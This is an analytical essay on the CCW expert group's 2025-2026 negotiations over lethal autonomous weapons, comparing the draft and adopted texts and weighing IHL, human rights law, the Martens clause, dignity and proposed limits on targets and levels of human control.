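The experts represent the 128 member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They decide by consensus, so any government can block a sentence. They were asked to draft "elements of an instrument" without settling whether that instrument would be a treaty. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a *rolling text* that he revised between rounds of talks. The group adopted the final version in the early hours of 5 September. Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva* calls the text non-binding and adds that the United States had sought flexibility, including on human judgement.

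The *Rolling text* (2025) of the GGE on LAWS, the expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems, is the draft as it stood on 18 December 2025. Two accounts describe how the adopted report differs from it. Human Rights Watch lists what it says Russia, the United States and others removed or weakened. In den Bosch summarised the report himself in a session a week later, and the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of that session.

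| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Adopted report, by these accounts |
|---|---|---|
| The human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Control and human judgement |
| The law that this role serves | "International law, in particular IHL" | International law applicable in armed conflict (the chair); only IHL (Human Rights Watch) |
| Ethical considerations | States should ensure due regard for them | Cut |
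| Predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability | Absent | Absent, after a return in between |
| Design and development | The rules must be taken into account in both | References cut |
| Making or transferring unlawful weapons | States "shall refrain", with exceptions for training and countermeasures | The chair deleted the paragraph on 3 September |

Human Rights Watch is right that the report dropped predictability and traceability only if the report is compared with the draft of early September. Both terms had already been removed by December 2025, as the organisation complained the next month in its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026). They were restored during 2026, and its delegate still praised them on 1 September in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026). According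 to the chair, the report still requires that people can understand how such weapons will be used and what effects to expect. That preserves part of what tracing needs, though a commander may find it hard to understand a weapon that he cannot predict.

The claim about the law is more doubtful. On 1 September the United States proposed the phrase "rules of international law applicable in armed conflict", according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another automatic transcript. Norway thought this meant much the same as the existing wording, since it would cover human rights law wherever that law applies in war. Two days later, according to that day's United Nations transcript, the chair aligned the paragraph on lawful use with the convention's preamble. So the report probably did not limit the law to IHL. But lawyers often use "the law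 applicable in armed conflict" as another name for IHL, so a government that wants to read the report narrowly can do so.

Nobody seems to dispute that the ethical considerations were removed from the text. Israel had found it confusing to mix them with legal duties in one paragraph, and the United Arab Emirates feared that readers would mistake them for additional legal obligations. Austria regretted that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

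The experts also changed how they characterised the weapons. According to the United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair read the new characterisation as depending on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. He distinguished a specific group of targets that the attackers have chosen, such as a particular formation, from a class of targets within which the system chooses. In his reading, the second case makes the system an autonomous weapon. NATO draws a similar distinction between approving vehicle X and approving vehicles of a certain type.

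### Whether control restates the law or adds to it

Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that, in the December draft, the chair had moved the phrase about human judgement and control from the part on existing law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons. The new placement suggested an additional rule, which several governments did not want.

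On 1 September Australia told the group that control and human judgement were a way to comply with IHL, not a separate legal obligation. Israel went further and wanted the paragraph to require only that the weapon be used lawfully. It objected to any wording that might require a person to decide, for each specific use, that the attack would be lawful. Denmark took a middle position, saying that IHL contains no explicit rule on human judgement and control, but that nobody can comply with distinction, proportionality and precautions without some human involvement.

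Belgium, which had originally wanted "meaningful human control", opposed merely restating IHL. It thought the text was useful because it spelled out what control meant for these weapons. The Red Cross thought IHL already required people to control a weapon's *effects* in the circumstances of a specific attack, though not necessarily to control the weapon directly.

The practical disagreement was over what a commander must still be able to do after launch. Under the chair's wording, people could exercise control directly or indirectly, provided they determined from the anticipated effects that the attack would comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that this determination could replace control. A commander could meet the requirement by concluding in good faith that an attack would be lawful, even if he had little or no power to restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a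 standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act.

A commander who studies the road before launching the munition to search the valley for a radar has shown care, but if he has no datalink, he cannot act when families stop beside the radar.

Ireland therefore proposed that people must keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that nobody could do this in air defence, where a threat arrives within seconds. Finland pointed out that every weapon has a point of no return, and added that an autonomous one might be able to abort an attack by itself after that point. Norway tried to save the proposal by reading it more narrowly, to mean that people must be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires that judgement. Norway cited the duty of constant care, which can require people to reassess an attack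 when circumstances change.

Norway's version seems the best account of existing law, but the disagreement then becomes about *when* the law requires a new judgement, and therefore about how hard an army must look for changes after launch.

The text could add most clearly to IHL through its list of practical measures. IHL contains no rule that limits how many attacks a weapon may make before someone authorises it again. The December draft mentioned the number of engagements, but the chair's proposal of 1 September left it out. Denmark welcomed the omission, while Nigeria, Norway and the Red Cross wanted the reference restored. Norway argued that limiting the number keeps the results in line with the commander's intent. The Red Cross said every measure on the list was a minimum requirement, whereas Canada, Israel and others regarded the measures as options that depended on the circumstances.

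One United States proposal would have gone further than the country's own directive. Borrowing from the convention's rules on mines, it called for forces to neutralise or deactivate an autonomous weapon, where feasible, once it no longer served the military purpose for which they had activated it. Under that measure, forces should have deactivated the munition over the river when the battalion needed the bridge. "Where feasible" leaves a large gap, since the enemy had jammed the link and deactivation may not have been feasible, but the proposal limits the weapon's use by its commander's purpose as well as by time and area.

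The final wording allows both views. The chair describes control and human judgement as a requirement. Hours before the adoption, Turkey stated for the record that it understood them to set no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law. It also declined to accept that every "must" in the report reflected customary law.

### The decision in November

The report went to the convention's Review Conference in Geneva, which ended early on 21 November. By September, 76 states supported negotiations on binding rules, including 70 members of the convention. Those 70 are a majority of its members, but a majority is not enough there. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that the United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement and that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate".

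The conference gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could still be a binding protocol. According to Anews, the UN's disarmament chief called this a significant achievement, while the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A month earlier, in a committee of the UN General Assembly, 163 states had called for negotiations.

The conference's president said the work would clarify which weapons states can prohibit under humanitarian law and which they can only regulate. Humanitarian law is therefore the standard for all of this work. If the law omits reasons that ought to affect an attack, the instrument may omit them too.

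### The case for relying on humanitarian law

Russia says that international law already applies fully to these weapons and that it sees no convincing argument for further restrictions. Whatever Russia's motives, this position has some merit. Humanitarian law binds both sides in a war, including rebel groups and governments that would never sign a new treaty. Commanders and military lawyers already know it, and courts have applied it for decades.

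The main terms of humanitarian law are also open-ended. People must judge in each situation what "feasible", "excessive" and "constant care" require, and these terms can require more as technology improves. A precaution that was impossible in 1977 may be easy with a drone overhead. A detailed treaty on autonomous weapons, by contrast, could be out of date before enough states had ratified it.

Humanitarian law has a provision for cases its drafters did not foresee, known as the *Martens clause*. At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, delegates could not agree on the status of civilians who took up arms against an occupying army, and the Russian delegate, Friedrich Martens, proposed a declaration to cover the gap. Under the version in the December draft, civilians and combatants in cases no treaty covers remain protected by principles derived from custom, "from the principles of humanity and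 from the dictates of public conscience". Armenia noted on 1 September that the clause was still in the text, and Human Rights Watch does not list it among the cuts.

Lawyers disagree about what the Martens clause does. On a narrow reading, it only confirms that customary law still applies where no treaty does. On a second reading, it requires states to interpret unclear rules humanely. On the broadest reading, humanity and public conscience can make a weapon or an attack unlawful by themselves. In 1996 the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. But the clause did not settle whether nuclear weapons were lawful, and the court could not agree that they were unlawful in every circumstance.

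A government cannot easily use the Martens clause to show that IHL is sufficient and also object to mentioning ethical considerations. If the clause gives conscience legal force, commanders must already take ethics into account, so a sentence about ethics would add no new obligation. If the clause is only a reminder about custom, it cannot supply the moral reasons that IHL lacks. The second reading is the most defensible. It helps where a rule is vague but does little where a rule plainly permits an attack.

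### The law outside humanitarian law

Several delegations argued on 1 September that IHL was only part of the relevant law. Bangladesh named human rights and the law on the use of force, and Ukraine added the law of the sea, air and space. *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, written for Transformer by researchers at a Stockholm peace institute, reports that policymakers are considering whether regulation should cover human rights and security as well as humanitarian harm.

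Human rights law differs most from IHL on the killing of people who could be arrested. In war, a soldier may generally kill an enemy fighter who is asleep. Under human rights law, police may normally use lethal force only when they cannot otherwise protect life. The two bodies of law overlap in occupied territory and in places far from the fighting. In 2006 Israel's Supreme Court held that the army should not kill a civilian who was taking part in hostilities if it could arrest him instead. An autonomous aircraft cannot arrest anyone, so whoever decides whether to send it has to consider whether arrest is possible.

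IHL also does not apply where there is no armed conflict. The UN human rights office has warned that autonomous weapons targeting people could reach criminal organisations, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). If a gang in a peaceful country used one to kill a rival, the gang would be committing murder but usually not breaching IHL. A treaty limited to IHL would not cover police use either.

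The law on resorting to force governs whether a state may fight at all, whereas IHL applies equally to an invader and to the country it invades. An invader's drone that attacked only tanks and never harmed a civilian could therefore comply fully with IHL in an illegal war. No sensor could fix this, and it would be odd to expect the drone to judge whether the war is legal. The war's illegality is a reason not to fight, and governments have to respond to it, as they do to political aims.

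These gaps are mostly in what the law covers, and the broader American phrase or a second treaty might close some of them. A harder problem would remain even if the experts named every relevant branch of law.

### A girl with a radio and a man in a bath

A commander's intent and the rules of engagement regularly give reasons to choose between equally lawful attacks, and nobody in Geneva denied this. If two bridges are both lawful targets and the commander needs one of them tomorrow, for example, the weapon should leave that one standing. The dispute is about whether a weapon's behaviour should also depend on moral reasons that no order mentions.

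Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, describes such a case in his book *Army of None* (2018). In 2004 he was with a sniper team in the mountains on Afghanistan's border with Pakistan when a girl of about five or six came out of a village with some goats. She walked a slow loop around the soldiers and kept glancing at them. They later realised she had a radio and was reporting their position. After she left, Taliban fighters arrived.

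Scharre thinks the law would have allowed them to shoot her. Civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities, scouting for fighters can count as taking part, and the rule sets no minimum age. Nobody on the team suggested shooting her, but he worries that a machine built to follow the law exactly would have done it.

Scharre's reading is open to dispute. A child that young may not understand what she is doing, and the Red Cross has argued that soldiers should use no more force than they need, which here would mean stopping her or moving away if they could. Several governments reject that view as a legal rule. But this legal question was not the team's reason for sparing her. An army that took Scharre's reading could have treated the girl and a thirty-year-old goatherd who did the same thing as equally lawful targets, and almost everyone would still want a weapon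 to treat them differently.

In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), the philosopher Michael Walzer collected stories of soldiers who had an enemy in their sights and did not fire. In one, the poet Robert Graves saw a German taking a bath behind the lines in the First World War. Graves disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who shot the German. In another, George Orwell, fighting in Spain, chose not to shoot a man who was holding up his trousers as he ran.

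Neither man had surrendered, and each would soon have been dressed and dangerous again. Walzer accepts that killing such soldiers breaks no rule of war, so the reason to hold fire is weaker than in the girl's case. Killing her would have been wrong even if it was legal, whereas sparing the bather was a mercy Graves did not owe him. A weapon that killed the bather would wrong him no more than a human sniper would.

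Still, armies that replaced snipers with such weapons would remove those acts of mercy from war. How much that matters depends on how common they are, which nobody knows. The sergeant's shot shows that they were never reliable. Soldiers who can act on sympathy can also act on revenge, and a machine does neither by itself. Not acting on revenge is an advantage, but a machine can have it without killing children who carry radios. Ideally, it would not act on anger but would still take into account that the scout is five.

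### Why not leave it to orders

A defender of IHL can accept all this and reply that such reasons belong in orders. Governments already issue rules of engagement that are stricter than the law. A commander could forbid weapons to attack anyone who looks younger than sixteen without waiting for 128 states to agree, and could change the rule if the enemy exploited it. The law has to suit every army in every war, so a treaty article about men in baths would make no sense.

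Another worry is that full legal protection for child scouts would give armed groups one more reason to recruit them. Decent armies already create some of that incentive by holding fire, but when the restraint comes from an order rather than the law, a commander can respond to the incentive without publicity.

This reply is right about where most of the detail should go. It is less convincing as an argument that the law needs nothing more, because orders have always relied on the people who receive them. Scharre's team had no rule about small girls with goats and did not need one. When commanders forget to forbid something cruel, soldiers can still refuse to do it. An autonomous weapon would carry out the attack, so its commanders have to think of every such case in advance.

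Commanders must also want to issue the order. If reasons exist only in orders, they are lost when the people who write the orders stop caring. In Gaza, the high command reportedly raised the number of civilian deaths it would accept, and officers attacked accordingly.

The law could deal with this without listing anyone's reasons for mercy, by restricting attacks in which nobody can refuse. The phrase about ethical considerations would have been a weak restriction, because due regard is easy to claim, and a limit on targets would be stronger.

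### Dignity

Some people want that limit for another reason. Christof Heyns, then the UN's expert on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine should not have the power of life and death over people. On this view, a weapon that matches a man to a profile treats him as an object to be processed, because nobody has considered whether he in particular should die and he has nobody to appeal to.

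Critics reply that war offers little dignity anyway. Shells and mines also kill people without anyone considering them as individuals, and human soldiers sometimes torture prisoners to death. If autonomous weapons killed fewer civilians, it would also be hard to justify the extra deaths caused by a human army on the grounds that they were more dignified. But the comparison with mines gives the critics only limited support, because most states have banned anti-personnel mines.

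Unlike the reasons in the last two cases, dignity is not a reason to choose one target over another. A good enough weapon might respond to the girl's age, but no camera could remove the objection that a machine is choosing whom to kill. The only remedy is to have a person choose, or not to use the weapon against people. Anyone who rejects the argument from dignity may still support the same restriction out of mercy, or because soldiers on foot can surrender at any moment.

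### Limits on targets and levels of control

The ICRC proposed two such restrictions to the experts. One would ban autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. The other would limit the rest to striking *military objectives by nature*, such as tanks, warships and air defence radars.

Other objects become lawful targets only through their circumstances. A school may be a military objective because of its use, if troops sleep there, and a mountain pass because of its location. A hotel may become one because of its purpose, if the enemy intends to make it a headquarters. Those facts can change while the weapon is in the air. The troops may leave the school, for example, without changing how it looks to the weapon. A warship remains a warship, so the weapon has less to get wrong. The Red Cross claims only that the risk is significantly lower. The weapon might still attack an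 army lorry in which villagers carry water, or a tank whose crew are standing on it to surrender.

Together, the two rules would bar these weapons from attacking the girl, the bather or the road bridge in the first example, but would allow the Harpy to attack radars. An army fighting insurgents could hardly use autonomous weapons, since insurgents own few tanks or radars. Governments that want machines to guard a border or clear a trench would have to keep a person involved in the decision. The drafts have also been moving away from these proposals. An earlier rolling text included the phrase "by nature", but the December draft referred only to "military objects".

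Amoroso and Tamburrini, who found planning-stage control too permissive, start from the person's task instead of the target. They think no single level of control suits every weapon, and they use Sharkey's five levels to set different requirements:

1. a person finds and selects the target and starts the attack;
2. a program suggests targets and a person chooses among them;
3. a program selects a target and a person must approve it;
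4. a program selects a target and a person has a limited time to veto the attack;
5. a program selects the target and attacks without anyone's involvement.

The first two levels would be the default for all weapons, because nobody can be sure how an autonomous one will behave. States could agree on exceptions by treaty. A system that shoots down incoming missiles is the obvious candidate for the fourth level, since its crew may have only seconds to react.

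Whatever the level, Amoroso and Tamburrini want the person to prevent unlawful attacks when the machine fails, to be someone a court could hold responsible, and to ensure that a moral agent makes the decisions about people's lives. The third goal goes beyond IHL. The girl's age would count under this goal, because a person who has to choose her as a target can refuse.

Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme would treat some weapons differently from the Red Cross's. It would forbid autonomous use of the Harpy, which operates at the fifth level, unless states agreed on an exception for radars. The Red Cross would allow that use, subject to limits on area, duration and other factors. The danger to a crowded bus beside the radar is a reason to prefer the stricter default.

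But a nominally high level of control can mean little in practice. Even the 20-second approvals reported from Gaza would count as the third level. The Red Cross's first rule depends much less on the operator's attention, because it excludes people from the targets the weapon can choose.
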